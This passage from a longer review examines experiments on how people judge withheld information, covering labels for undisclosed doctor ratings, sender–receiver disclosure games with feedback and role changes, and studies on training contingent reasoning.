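Sah and Read found no significant difference between the label and full disclosure, and concluded that students had shown the maximum skepticism predicted by game theory. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The students' answers varied widely, and each of the four groups had roughly 29 students if they were about equal in size. On that assumption, the two averages and their standard deviations are compatible with a true difference anywhere between 10 points against the doctor who declined to disclose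 and 17 points in that doctor's favour. The fourth experiment could therefore have missed an advantage as large as the one in the second experiment, where refusing gained a very poor doctor about 15 points over disclosure.

To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers must decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. With answers this varied, they would need about 200 students in each group just to narrow the uncertainty to five points either way.

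The benchmark is also too lenient. Doctor X's true rating was 50, but a student who assumed the worst would have guessed 30, and so should have been even less willing to choose Doctor X than someone who saw the true profile. At most, the result suggests that students who didn't see the rating judged Doctor X about as harshly as the true rating warranted.

### Attention or blame

Sah and Read attribute the effect of "refused" mainly to salience, meaning that the word makes it harder to overlook that the doctor withheld the rating. But the word also makes the doctor sound uncooperative. People could avoid the doctor because they dislike that, without having drawn any better conclusion about the missing rating.

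The second experiment offers some support for this objection. The labels "Doctor did not provide" and "Doctor refused to provide" appeared in the same field and were about equally easy to see, yet the likelihood of choosing Dr Green was almost 11 points lower with "refused". Noticing the gap can hardly explain that difference, so the stronger word must have changed what people believed about the doctor or how they felt.

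In the first experiment, participants also rated Dr Y's competence, credibility and integrity on seven-point scales. The combined average was 5.10 when the rating was missing at random, 5.11 when the doctor "did not provide" it, and 4.48 when the doctor "refused". The word "refused" lowered participants' general opinion of Dr Y as well as their guess about the missing rating. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because a patient who suspects a low score for quality of care should also think less of the doctor's competence.

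*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how observers judge people who choose not to answer sensitive questions. Observers judged them negatively because they trusted them less, and the people who withheld answers often didn't foresee this. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants preferred someone who gave embarrassing answers to someone who refused to answer, even after learning that the hidden facts were less unpleasant than the embarrassing answers. If participants had used the refusal only to estimate the hidden facts, learning those facts should have removed the penalty.

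Openly declining to answer has a similar drawback in ordinary conversation, where it can damage trust and liking, according to *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020). The paper's examples of difficult questions include whether someone has other job offers and when they plan to have children, and people can have good reasons for not answering either.

Sah and Read replaced "refused" with "declined", a less loaded word, in their later experiments. Among people who judged straight away in the third experiment, "declined" still lowered the likelihood of choosing the doctor by 7.5 points compared with "did not provide". It also reduced the share of participants who gave innocent explanations for the missing rating from 19% to 8%. Part of the effect therefore comes from the information the word conveys, since a doctor who declined must have had the chance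 to disclose.

The objection is partly right. People learn from a strong label that the withholding was deliberate, which is useful, but the label probably also makes them blame the doctor somewhat. Sah and Read didn't measure the two effects separately. A study could do so by revealing afterwards that the refused rating was a good one. Any remaining reluctance to choose the doctor would then come from blame, as it seems to have done in the experiments on personal secrets.

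The wording of a label can strongly affect how readers interpret missing information. Discover magazine noted that the dating site Match.com marked unanswered profile questions with a cheerful "I'll tell you later!", which invites no suspicion. The opposite mistake would be to write "refused" beside the name of a new doctor who has no ratings yet. To label a doctor fairly as having declined, the labeller must know that the doctor had the rating and turned down a chance to publish it. Where the law can't require the information, Sah and Read recommend offering every provider that chance and telling consumers who declined.

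### When the missing fact turns up

A label may also send people looking for the missing information, but people can give too much weight to a fact they learn late. In *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information* (Wright, Clarkson and Kardes, 2015), 220 people evaluated a holiday package. Some saw all nine features at once, while others saw six, gave a first evaluation and then saw the remaining three. Favourable information revealed late raised people's interest in buying more than the same information shown from the start, and unfavourable information revealed late lowered it more.

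The measure makes this result look stronger than it is, because participants reported how much their interest had changed since their first evaluation, and those who had seen everything from the start had no new reason to change their minds. However, first evaluations did not differ significantly among people who had seen three good features, three bad ones or neither. That gives some support to the idea that the same facts have little effect in a long list but more when people see them on their own. In a later study, the effect disappeared among people who generally dislike changing their minds.

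*The Mere Search Effect* (Kim and Hedgcock, 2025) has a cleaner comparison. All the participants had the same information when they decided, but some had seen all of it from the start and others had searched for one missing item. The item influenced decisions more when people had searched for it. For example, people who had looked up the side effects of malaria drugs were more strongly put off by the drug with the worse side effects. They also remembered the side effects better, which partly explained the difference, and a simple delay did not fully explain it.

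A patient who overlooks a missing trustworthiness rating judges the doctor without it, but one who notices the gap and looks it up may then let that rating outweigh the other four. Showing all five ratings together from the start avoids both problems.

### How suspicious a patient should be

Sah and Read describe people as charitable when they guess that a doctor's missing rating is better than the worst possible one. But guessing somewhat above the worst is correct if doctors with decent ratings also withhold them, and two further experiments show that they might.

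In one of them, 310 people played doctors writing their own profiles. Sah and Read gave each a trustworthiness rating of 50, 70 or 80, on the same 30-to-90 range as in the fourth experiment, and explained that if they withheld it, patients would see a blank field. Only 28% of those with a 50 disclosed it, compared with 54% of those with a 70 and 88% of those with an 80. Most published what looked good and hid what looked bad. Only 9% gave a reason that considered what patients might conclude from a blank. The pattern was similar among 56 physicians and other health professionals, with 15% of those with a 50 disclosing it, compared with 80% of those with an 80.

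In the larger group, 135 people withheld their rating: 81 with a 50, 41 with a 70 and 13 with an 80. The average hidden rating was therefore

(81 × 50 + 41 × 70 + 13 × 80) / 135 = 59

A patient with calibrated skepticism would guess 59 on seeing a blank in this group. A naive patient who guessed the average of all 310 ratings, about 66, would be 7 points too high. A patient who assumed the worst would guess 30 and be 29 points too low.

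The figure of 59 depends on the ratings Sah and Read assigned and on the field being left blank. A harsher label could change which doctors stay silent. If every doctor with a 70 or an 80 disclosed it to avoid being labelled as having "refused", only those with a 50 would stay silent, and the correct guess would fall to 50.

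## Feedback after each round and experience as the sender

The patients in Sah and Read's experiments never found out what the missing rating was, so they could not learn how far off their guesses were. Outcome feedback, which reveals the hidden value after each judgment, would have shown them. With role experience, people take turns as the sender and learn firsthand why someone might stay silent. Jin and colleagues tested both methods with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, using their game in which one player can stay silent about a value and another guesses it.

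### Forty-five rounds with a secret number

The computer formed new random pairs in every round. The instructions called the hidden quality, from 1 to 5, a "secret number" and the players an "S Player" and an "R Player", without mentioning products or prices. They explained that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report the number. Receivers could guess in steps of a half.

Both players earned points in every round:

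receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |secret number − guess|^1.4

sender's points = 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

A receiver therefore got 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for missing by one, and lost 29 for missing by four. Whatever the secret number was, the sender got 110 if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. Participants saw these payoffs in a table, so they didn't have to use the formulas.

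Of the 324 participants, 114 kept one role throughout and received no feedback. Another 120 also received no feedback, but the computer randomly reassigned their roles before every round, so about 94% of them had played both roles by round 5. The other 90 changed roles in the same way and after each round saw a screen showing the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own points.

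Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 45% of the time and a 1 only 11%. Over all 45 rounds, receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.24 on average with fixed roles (the hidden numbers averaged 1.73), 2.28 with changing roles (1.80), and 1.90 with changing roles and feedback (1.68). The table gives the same averages for each third of the session, with the hidden number in brackets.

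| Treatment | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 (1.81) | 2.21 (1.78) | 2.18 (1.59) |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 (1.88) | 2.25 (1.83) | 2.09 (1.67) |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 (1.90) | 1.90 (1.62) | 1.50 (1.46) |

By the last 15 rounds, the feedback group was almost exactly right on average, while receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were still 0.59 too high.

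Receivers' accuracy improved more slowly than the drop in their guesses suggests. Between the first and second thirds, the feedback group lowered its guesses by 0.29, but the hidden numbers fell by 0.28, so the error hardly changed. The hidden numbers fell because senders were learning too. A sender with a 2 can gain by hiding it when receivers guess 2.2, but not when they guess 1.5, so senders revealed more of their 2s and the numbers still hidden were lower on average. Receivers caught up only in the last third.

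However, the feedback group needed few examples to learn. Its 90 people faced 675 blanks in total, or seven or eight each. Receivers with fixed roles faced 15 or 16 each and showed no clear improvement, so they learned little from repetition alone.

Some evidence also suggests that the feedback group learned calibrated skepticism rather than cynicism. A cynic would have guessed 1 after every blank, but the group's average guess was 1.50. Feedback didn't make receivers doubt the numbers that senders reported. When the sender reported a 5, receivers in the feedback group guessed 4.97 on average, compared with 4.71 in the fixed-role group. Individual guesses were less accurate than the average, however. In the last 15 rounds, those in the feedback group still missed the best available guess by about half a point, compared with 0.85 in the fixed-role group.

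The effective sample is also smaller than the number of participants, because people who play each other for 45 rounds influence one another. Sessions had about 14 people, so the feedback group probably came from only about six sessions. If senders in one session happened to disclose more from early on, all the receivers there would have had an easier task.

### Changing roles, raising the stakes and showing the totals

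The two groups without feedback differed only in role experience, and their guesses over the whole session were statistically indistinguishable. This is surprising, because the people who changed roles understood as senders why a 2 was worth hiding. They estimated that receivers guessed 2.14 after a blank, close to the true figure of 2.28, and 87% of their decisions as senders were consistent with reporting a number only if it was above the guess they expected. As receivers, they still overestimated the numbers that other people hid.

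A sender knows the number and only has to decide what to do with it, while a receiver has to imagine what the sender would have done with each of five possible numbers. Jin and colleagues suggest that this hypothetical thinking is harder.

Changing roles may have helped a little. The error in the last 15 rounds was 0.42 with changing roles and 0.59 with fixed roles, but the difference in trends was at best marginally significant. People who changed roles also made fewer senseless guesses when they could see the number. Perhaps playing the sender helps people understand the rules but doesn't teach them what number to infer from silence. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 212 people at New York University, again with changing roles and no feedback, receivers guessed 2.08 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.63.

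Receivers did not improve significantly when more money was at stake. Guessing 2.5 when the hidden number was 1 had cost a receiver with a fixed role 35 points, or 14 cents, which was perhaps too little to matter. After round 45, Jin and colleagues therefore gave everyone in the fixed-role group one more decision at ten times the usual rate, against a computer that replayed another participant's earlier behaviour. The 57 receivers fell short of the best expected earnings by 9.3%, compared with 10.5% before. The 57 senders did improve, from a shortfall of 5.5% to 3.4%, so higher stakes seem to help people who already know what to do.

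Kindness towards senders, who earn more from high guesses, doesn't explain the errors either. When 26 of the New York participants guessed once more against a computer, so that no sender would lose money from a low guess, their average guess rose slightly instead of falling.

The remaining attempt gave people the facts in bulk. After round 45, everyone who had changed roles saw how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, and then played five more rounds. In the group without feedback, out of every 100 blanks, about 50 had hidden a 1, 31 a 2, 11 a 3, and four each a 4 and a 5. The average of these is

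(50 × 1 + 31 × 2 + 11 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 5) / 100 = 1.81

People could have seen from the totals that half of all blanks hid a 1, even without calculating the average. Yet their guesses barely changed, averaging 2.13 in the last five rounds before they saw the totals and 2.17 afterwards. The test was brief, with about one blank per person, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but nothing suggests a large one.

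In the group with feedback, guesses rose from 1.43 to 1.61. This increase was not statistically significant, but it would have been a reasonable response to the totals, which were outdated. They covered all 45 rounds, over which the hidden numbers in this group averaged 1.68, but in the latest five rounds the average was only 1.33. Anyone who trusted the totals would have raised a guess that was already nearly right. Statistics about what senders hid in the past can mislead when senders have since changed their behaviour.

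No group received feedback while keeping fixed roles, so the experiment can't show whether feedback works just as well without experience as the sender or only works in combination with it. The combination could matter because the feedback screen also showed senders what the receiver had guessed. People who changed roles could hide a 1, see someone else guess 2.5, and recognise the mistake when they next faced a blank themselves. A person who was always the receiver would never see this.

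### Talking it over, and a story about restaurants

In ordinary life, people can ask a friend for advice, and they deal with shops and restaurants more often than with secret numbers. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether advice or a familiar setting makes receivers less naive. At the University of Nottingham, 303 people played 30 rounds of almost the same game, with fixed roles and no feedback. Each sender now faced two receivers, who guessed separately.

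In one treatment, the two receivers could chat by computer for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner, the receivers were customers, and the secret number was a food hygiene rating on a card similar to those in British restaurants. When the sender left the number blank, receivers guessed 2.26 on average in the plain version, 2.23 with the chat and 2.19 with the restaurant story. The hidden numbers averaged 1.96, 1.96 and 1.82 respectively, so all three groups were too trusting, and neither change made a significant difference.

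These errors are smaller than those at Harvard because the senders hid more of the middling numbers, which brought the right answer closer to the receivers' guesses. The guesses themselves were about the same as those of the Harvard groups without feedback.

The chats show why conversation helped so little. Of 2,302 messages, only 70 offered a reason for the sender's silence, such as that it "probably means its low", while 611 were about what the receivers would guess. Such reasons came up at least once in 56% of pairs, and pairs who discussed them more tended to guess lower, although this result was only marginally significant. But neither partner could prove such a reason right, because they never saw a hidden number. Montero and Sheth contrast this with logical puzzles, where consultation helps because people recognise the correct answer once someone explains it.

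The restaurant story changed what senders expected, but customers didn't become any more suspicious. Senders thought customers would guess 1.89 after a blank, compared with 2.29 in the plain version.

Real diners must also consider more explanations for a missing rating. Montero and Sheth quote a 2019 survey for the Food Standards Agency, which runs the British rating scheme. 62% of respondents associated a missing sticker with poor hygiene, 17% thought nobody had inspected the business, and 9% thought the owner hadn't got round to putting the sticker up. The laboratory game rules out the innocent explanations, because every sender has a number and those who don't report it have chosen to hide it.

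### Better guesses, but what had people learned?

After the 45 rounds at Harvard, Jin and colleagues asked people what percentage of senders had reported each number. The feedback group estimated that senders had reported a 2 in 32% of cases, when the true figure was 50%. The group with fixed roles and no feedback estimated 27%, when the true figure was 42%. The feedback group's estimate was, if anything, further off, which suggests that feedback had not taught people how senders behave.

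The feedback group believed that senders hid most of their 2s and many of their 3s. Given those beliefs, they should have expected a fairly high number behind a blank, but they still guessed 1.50. They seem to have learned what number to guess for a blank in this game without learning much about why senders left it.

The changes from one guess to the next fit this explanation. Among people whose last guess after a blank was 2, 2.5 or 3, those who had just been told it was too high lowered their next guess by almost 0.4 more than those who had guessed too high but weren't told. People could produce this pattern by following the simple rule "guess lower if the last guess was too high", without thinking about the sender's motives. In the 2016 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues accordingly wrote that feedback "does not reduce strategic naïveté". They distinguish between learning by repeating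 what has paid and learning by revising beliefs about others.

The evidence for this distinction has weaknesses. People weren't paid for accurate percentages, and they had to recall 45 rounds during which senders had become more open. Poor memory doesn't convincingly explain their low estimates, though, because answers based on recent rounds should have been higher than the true overall figure. Montero and Sheth paid for accurate beliefs and asked every five rounds, and their receivers also underestimated how often senders disclosed the middle and high numbers. But those receivers had no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have corrected their beliefs.

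The 2018 revision by Jin and colleagues is less definite. It reports that stated beliefs were significantly less naive with feedback than with fixed roles and no feedback, but only after Jin and colleagues excluded 14 people across the treatments who made sophisticated guesses but stated naive beliefs. Six of them had received feedback. The exclusion is questionable, because we would expect to find such people if feedback improves guesses without improving beliefs. The abstract of the published version (2021) no longer includes the conclusion about strategic naivety, and describes many receivers as insufficiently skeptical "in the absence of repeated feedback".

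Receivers can make mistakes in handling probabilities as well as mistakes about the sender's strategy. Guan (2024), in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, separated the two and found that they were similar in size and largely independent. A feedback screen shows people how far off they were, but not which mistake they made. They can offset both by lowering their next guess, without understanding either.

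That is good enough as long as the game stays the same. Suppose someone has learned to guess 1.5 after a blank, then enters a market where half of the sellers have never tested their product and the right guess is 2.57. The old guess is off by 1.07, more than twice a naive buyer's error. Someone who had learned why senders stay silent would at least have known to consider whether this seller had anything to hide.

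### From two quality levels to four

Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, tested directly whether people can carry over what they learn. Their 372 participants at the University of California, Davis, played 30 rounds as buyers and sellers, changing roles at random. A seller with a good of quality 2 could state the exact quality or give a vague but true answer such as "2, 3 or 4". The buyer then chose how many units to buy, from 1 to 4, and did best when the number matched the quality. A fully skeptical buyer assumes that the true quality is the lowest one included in a vague answer.

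After each round, players saw only their own payoffs. A buyer could work out the quality from this, but only by going back to the payoff table, where each quality gave a different payoff for a given number of units. One who bought three units and earned $10, for example, could tell that the quality was 2.

Half the participants played with four quality levels throughout. The others spent the first 15 rounds on an easier version with only two levels, 2 and 3, before moving on to four. Li and Schipper expected the easier version to be good preparation because it requires the same reasoning in fewer steps.

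In Li and Schipper's experiment, starting with a smaller game did not improve play in the larger one. They counted a round as a success if the lowest quality in the seller's message was the true one and the buyer bought that number of units, which would happen about 12% of the time under random play. The group that played with four quality levels throughout succeeded in 76% of its rounds. The group that started with two levels succeeded in 73% of those rounds and in 69% after moving to four. Li and Schipper found only weak signs of learning over the 30 rounds and concluded that participants had trouble transferring what they had learned from the smaller game to the larger one.

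The group that switched had played only half as many rounds with four levels, so its lower score doesn't show that the easier version did harm. The measure also combines the seller's choice with the buyer's, so it gives little information about buyers alone. Still, people who had grasped the general argument in the small game should have had an advantage in the larger one, and there is no sign that they did. This fits the idea that people learn from experience what to do in a particular game and have to start again in the next.

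### Auctions for unseen goods

Buyers in a market can learn to assume the worst about information that sellers withhold. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up laboratory markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind. Buyers did not assume the worst about blind items at first, but prices and qualities unraveled step by step, and the theory in which buyers assume the worst predicted behaviour well. By the end, the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most.

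Naivety has sharper consequences in an auction than in the guessing game. The buyer who most overestimates a blind item is likely to win it and pay too much, so the most naive buyer tends to get the clearest lesson. In the guessing game at Harvard, a receiver who guessed 2.5 instead of 1.5 earned only a few cents less and, without the feedback screen, never knew it.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because other biases can affect auction results, as Jin and colleagues point out. For example, bidders who pay their own bid have a reason to offer less than they think an item is worth, so a low price for a blind item may not reflect a correct inference about its quality.

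A newer experiment, *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025), made things easier for the people disclosing. It varied whether participants decided one after another and whether disclosure was cheap. Both changes reduce the reasoning that unraveling requires, and with both in place almost everyone disclosed. Receivers' errors do them less harm when fewer people stay silent, but this result doesn't show that receivers would learn to interpret silence correctly.

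### When feedback can teach

In the guessing game at Harvard, players got immediate feedback on their own guess after every blank. The feedback was also hard to misread, because 85% of the hidden numbers in the feedback group were a 1 or a 2. Someone who kept guessing 2.5 therefore learned about six times out of seven that the guess was too high.

Feedback has helped less where it was harder to interpret. It did not help Enke's participants, whose errors went in both directions and who never saw the hidden balls. The urn experiment by Farina and colleagues combined full feedback with fixed roles, so it comes closest to the treatment missing at Harvard. Its receivers still overestimated the chance of a red urn after an empty message. A receiver who says 50% when the right answer is 35% will see a red urn about one time in three, and each one seems to confirm that the guess was reasonable,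 so it takes many rounds to notice the error.

The table of totals at Harvard lacked several of these advantages, since it came late, appeared only once and described everybody's behaviour instead of the reader's own mistakes. Any of these shortcomings could explain why it failed. Nobody has varied them one at a time in this game, so it is unclear how many of the advantages feedback needs to work.

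Few purchases offer all of these conditions. Regular buyers soon discover whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its colour, to use Jin and colleagues' examples, even if the packet didn't mention it. But a customer can eat a meal and still not know how much fat was in the salad dressing or how clean the restaurant kitchen was. People who buy houses and cars often do discover the hidden facts, but most buy too few to get the seven or eight lessons that the Harvard participants had.

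In the laboratory, receivers also learned the hidden number whatever they guessed. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the truth only if they take the risk. A diner who trusts a restaurant without a posted rating may fall ill and become more careful, but one who avoids all such restaurants never finds out which of them had clean kitchens. Such experience can correct excessive trust but gives people who are already too suspicious no reason to change their minds.

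## Teaching people to reason case by case

Feedback showed the receivers at Harvard what number to guess after a blank, but not how to work it out. Working it out takes contingent reasoning, or contingent thinking, which *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) defines as "reasoning through all possible contingencies without knowing which is realized". A receiver who sees a blank has to consider, for each number from 1 to 5, what a sender with that number would have done. A sender with a 5 would have shown it, and so would most senders with a 4 or a 3, so the hidden number is probably a 1 or a 2.

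Each step is easy, but many receivers don't seem to take them unprompted. Receivers in a disclosure game may also go wrong because they misjudge the other players. To isolate the difficulty with the reasoning itself, economists have used problems in which computers follow a published rule. They have then tried to improve people's reasoning, sometimes by presenting the problem differently and sometimes by giving them practice.

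### Buying a company of unknown value

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, used a simple version of a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985. A company's value is either 20 or 120, with equal probability. The company is worth 1.5 times that value to the buyer, who has to name a price without knowing the value. The sale goes through only if the price is at least as high as the value.

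It is tempting to reason that the company is worth 70 on average, or 105 to the buyer, so a price of 70 should leave a profit of 35. But at 70 the buyer can only get the bad company. Taking the two cases separately gives the right answer:

| Price | Profit if the value is 20 | Profit if the value is 120 | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | no sale, 0 | 5 |
| 70 | 30 − 70 = −40 | no sale, 0 | −20 |
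| 120 | 30 − 120 = −90 | 180 − 120 = 60 | −15 |

The buyer who offers 70 makes the same kind of mistake as a naive receiver, by treating the companies available at that price as a fair sample of all companies. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) connects this mistake to selection, and here the buyer's own price determines which companies are selected.

Martínez-Marquina and colleagues gave this problem to 188 people on Mechanical Turk. Another 183 people faced two companies, with values of 20 and 120, and named a single price that applied to both. A price of 20 bought only the first company, for a profit of 10. A price of 120 bought both, for a total of −90 + 60 = −30. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that each price earned the same on average in both versions, which left uncertainty as the only difference.

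Participants played 20 rounds in which the values varied and the lower one was the best price, then five in which the values were close together, such as 52 and 58, and the higher one was best. They received no feedback. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as choosing well if they named the best price in all of the last ten rounds. Only 19.7% did so with one uncertain company, compared with 41.5% with two certain ones.

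This strict standard makes the difference look larger than counting single decisions does. In the first ten rounds, 42.3% of prices in the uncertain version equaled the lower value, compared with 52.3% in the certain version.

Uncertainty was also only part of the difficulty. Among people who faced a single company of known value, 62.6% named exactly that value in all of the last ten rounds. Adding a second certain company lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points, and making the two companies possibilities rather than certainties lowered it by another 22. The 37% who made mistakes with a single company had only one case to consider, so better contingent reasoning alone would not have helped them.

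A price of 120 could also be a deliberate gamble. At the end of the experiment, people chose between lotteries that reproduced the results of a low and a high price, and about 70% never took the riskier lottery. The main result was almost unchanged after allowing for those who did.

People's written advice to future participants suggests that many in the uncertain version went wrong by overlooking some of the outcomes. There were four to compare, because there were two prices worth considering and two possible values. In the two-company version, 52.5% of people mentioned all four in some way, compared with 26.6% in the uncertain version. Some people in the uncertain version wrote mainly about the large gain from buying the good company. Yet most of them rejected the equivalent gamble when they saw both of its outcomes in a lottery, so they had apparently overlooked the possible loss rather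 than accepted it.

Removing uncertainty also helped in a very different task, though less. People guessed the colour of a box when, for example, six out of ten boxes were green. Always guessing the more common colour is best, but many people divide their guesses in proportion to the colours. The share of people who consistently guessed well was about 10 percentage points higher when their guess applied to all ten boxes than when it applied to one box drawn at random.

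### Votes that matter only in some cases

A voter has to reason by cases too, because a vote makes no difference unless the others are split. In Esponda and Vespa (2014), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, the participant and two computers voted on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. The participant knew how many balls of each colour were in the jar but did not see the one drawn. If it was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each computer voted blue with a known probability and otherwise red. The participant won $2 if the majority chose the right colour.

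The best vote is always blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. The computers already form a red majority whenever the ball is red, so the participant's vote can change the result only when the ball is blue. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, a working paper by Esponda and Vespa (2012), reports that 79% of participants without feedback still failed to use this strategy after several rounds. With detailed feedback after each round, 50% failed.

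Other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own. If the computers disagreed, the ball had to be blue, and only 22% of people failed to work this out. Most could therefore draw the inference when they saw the computers disagree, but not when they had to imagine it.

In another version, the computers' votes were unrelated to the ball's colour, and the participant won if at least one of the three votes was correct. The computers' rules guaranteed at least one red vote, so a participant who voted blue was certain to win, because both colours would have a vote. Esponda and Vespa found that 65% of participants missed this, so the error doesn't depend on the other voters knowing something that the participant doesn't.

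The unusual rules may have made the task harder. Ward (2019), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, notes that earlier experiments on jury voting had found much more strategic behaviour. In Ward's own experiment, a large share of people handled several versions of a jury game, but most failed when the computers voted against their own evidence, although the mathematics was the same. Perhaps people reason by cases more easily when they find the others' behaviour natural. However, receivers in the disclosure games still had trouble, even though hiding bad news is fairly natural behaviour.

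In a later experiment (Esponda and Vespa, *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*), the votes stayed hidden and only the description changed. The jar held seven red balls and three blue ones. One computer always voted red and the other always voted for the true colour, so blue was again the best vote. According to Niederle and Vespa, about 15% of people chose it. When the instructions explained that the participant's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% did. The vote already worked this way under majority voting, but the new wording directed people to the only case in which their vote mattered.

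Niederle and Vespa also describe an experiment on college applications by Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman. Participants applied to two of three colleges before learning their result on a single test, a random score from 0 to 99. College A was worth $10 and required a score of 50, college B was worth $5 and required 45, and college C was worth $2.50 and accepted everyone. About half of the participants applied to A and B. But the second choice matters only if A rejects the applicant, and only five of the 50 scores too low for A are high enough for B. An applicant rejected by A therefore has a one-in-ten chance of $5 with B, compared with a certain $2.50 with C. Drawing participants' attention to this reasoning helped somewhat.

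Researchers have used similar aids in auctions, public-goods games and a market experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker that compared learning from hypothetical and realized prices. But Niederle and Vespa acknowledge that these are mostly simple laboratory problems, and that it is uncertain how much of people's error in more complex settings has the same cause.

### Two numbers to disclose instead of one

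Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, looked for an aid that would work in a disclosure game without special instructions. They reasoned that a sender's motives should be easier to see when a blank appears beside a number the sender has disclosed. For example, if a job applicant proves only one of two skills, an employer can compare the two decisions directly.

The participants were 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played almost the same game as at Harvard, with fixed roles, no feedback and one secret number from 1 to 5. For the other half, the sender had two independent secret numbers and could show both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number. There were 50 rounds.

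Senders with two numbers showed only one in 37% of rounds, and in 87% of these cases the number they hid was no higher than the one they showed. They also disclosed more bad news, with the share of 1s and 2s they revealed rising from 16.5% to 33.4%, mainly because they showed more 2s.

Receivers, however, became slightly less skeptical. Their average guess for a hidden number rose from 2.25 in the game with one number to 2.58 in the game with two. The hidden numbers averaged 1.79 in the first game and about 1.87 in the second, so the average overestimate grew from roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

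In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also paid participants for accurate predictions. Senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 after seeing two blanks, but only 1.75 when one number was visible. They assumed that receivers would compare the hidden number with the visible one, but receivers did not. Receivers believed that a hidden number averaged 2.36 after two blanks and 2.44 when they could see the other number, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also thought the hidden number was fairly likely to be higher than the visible one, which happened only about 13% of the time.

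Receivers still benefited from this misjudgment, because they had fewer blanks to interpret. But the result suggests that placing the relevant facts side by side isn't enough. The successful instructions in the voting experiment identified the case that the decision depended on, while the Maryland screen had no prompt to consider why a sender who was willing to show a 4 had left the other number blank.

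It isn't clear why the guesses rose. Receivers might trust a sender who shows at least one number, but that wouldn't explain why their guesses were also higher after two blanks, when the sender had shown nothing. With only ten sessions, some of the difference could be chance.

### What people keep when the help is gone

A clearer presentation can help people make a better decision without teaching them to reason better. To find out whether they have learned anything, an experimenter has to remove the help and test them again.

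Esponda and Vespa did this with the people who had voted correctly when they could see the computers' votes. These participants then played the original version, with the votes hidden, and 79% failed, the same share as among people who had played that version from the start without feedback. The group should have done better even if the practice had taught them nothing, because it excluded everyone who had failed with the votes visible.

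Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found a small benefit from practice. More than 200 people spent 25 rounds naming prices for companies of known value before moving on to the uncertain version. The experimenters gave another 41 people advice from five earlier participants before the task. The table compares these attempts to prepare people with the two successful changes to the problem itself.

| What the experimenters changed | Chose well without it | Chose well with it |
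| --- | --- | --- |
| *The problem* | | |
| Two certain companies replaced one uncertain company | 20% | 42% |
| Instructions said that the vote counts only if the computers disagree | 15% | 54% |
| *The person's preparation* | | |
| Practice with companies of known value, then an uncertain one | 20% | 28% |
| Advice from five people, then an uncertain company | 20% | 24% |
| Success with visible votes, then hidden votes | 21% | 21% |

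Advice had this weak effect even though 95% of the people who received it saw at least one explanation that covered all four outcomes. Advice worked much better in the two-company version, where 72.5% of those who received it chose well, compared with 41.5% of those who didn't. People apparently found an explanation easier to use when both companies existed. But these groups had only about 40 people each, and the experimenters had set them up mainly to reward good advice, so the quality of the advice also differed between versions.

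A prompt might help people use what they already know. Niederle and Vespa describe a guessing game in which people could almost always respond well to a strategy the experimenter gave them, and could often reproduce their own earlier choices. But they did much worse at responding to those earlier choices unless the experimenter first asked them to reproduce the choices. This could explain why receivers at Harvard gained so little from having been senders.

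The remedy would be to ask each receiver before the guess, "What would you have done with a 2?" Similar questions have had mixed results in other games. In one experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, people who first predicted the other player's move were much less likely to cooperate, a sign that they had begun to take that move into account. In other experiments, asking for predictions had no detectable effect.

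It is also doubtful that contingent reasoning is a single skill. In a second experiment, Ward had the same people play a jury voting game and an auction for an item of uncertain value. A juror should consider what must be true if their vote decides the verdict, and a bidder what must be true if their bid wins. Someone with a general ability to reason this way should do well in both, but Ward found little evidence that performance in the two games was related. Noisy measurements could hide a modest connection. Still, the result agrees with Li and Schipper's finding that participants gained nothing from practising on a smaller version of the same disclosure game.

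In these experiments, practice and advice on one disclosure problem did little to help people with the next. But none of the experiments taught people an explicit procedure, such as listing every possible hidden value and crossing out those the sender would have shown, and then tested whether they could use it on an unfamiliar problem. A proper course in such a procedure might help more.

### An hour of training against six biases

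The best evidence that training can improve judgment more generally concerns other errors. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, funded by a US intelligence research agency, on errors that affect its analysts. Members of the public in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. They did the training only once.

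The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to interpret evidence to support it. It also covered people's belief that they are less biased than others, and their tendency to explain someone's behaviour by character instead of situation. The second experiment covered anchoring on the first number one sees, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does.

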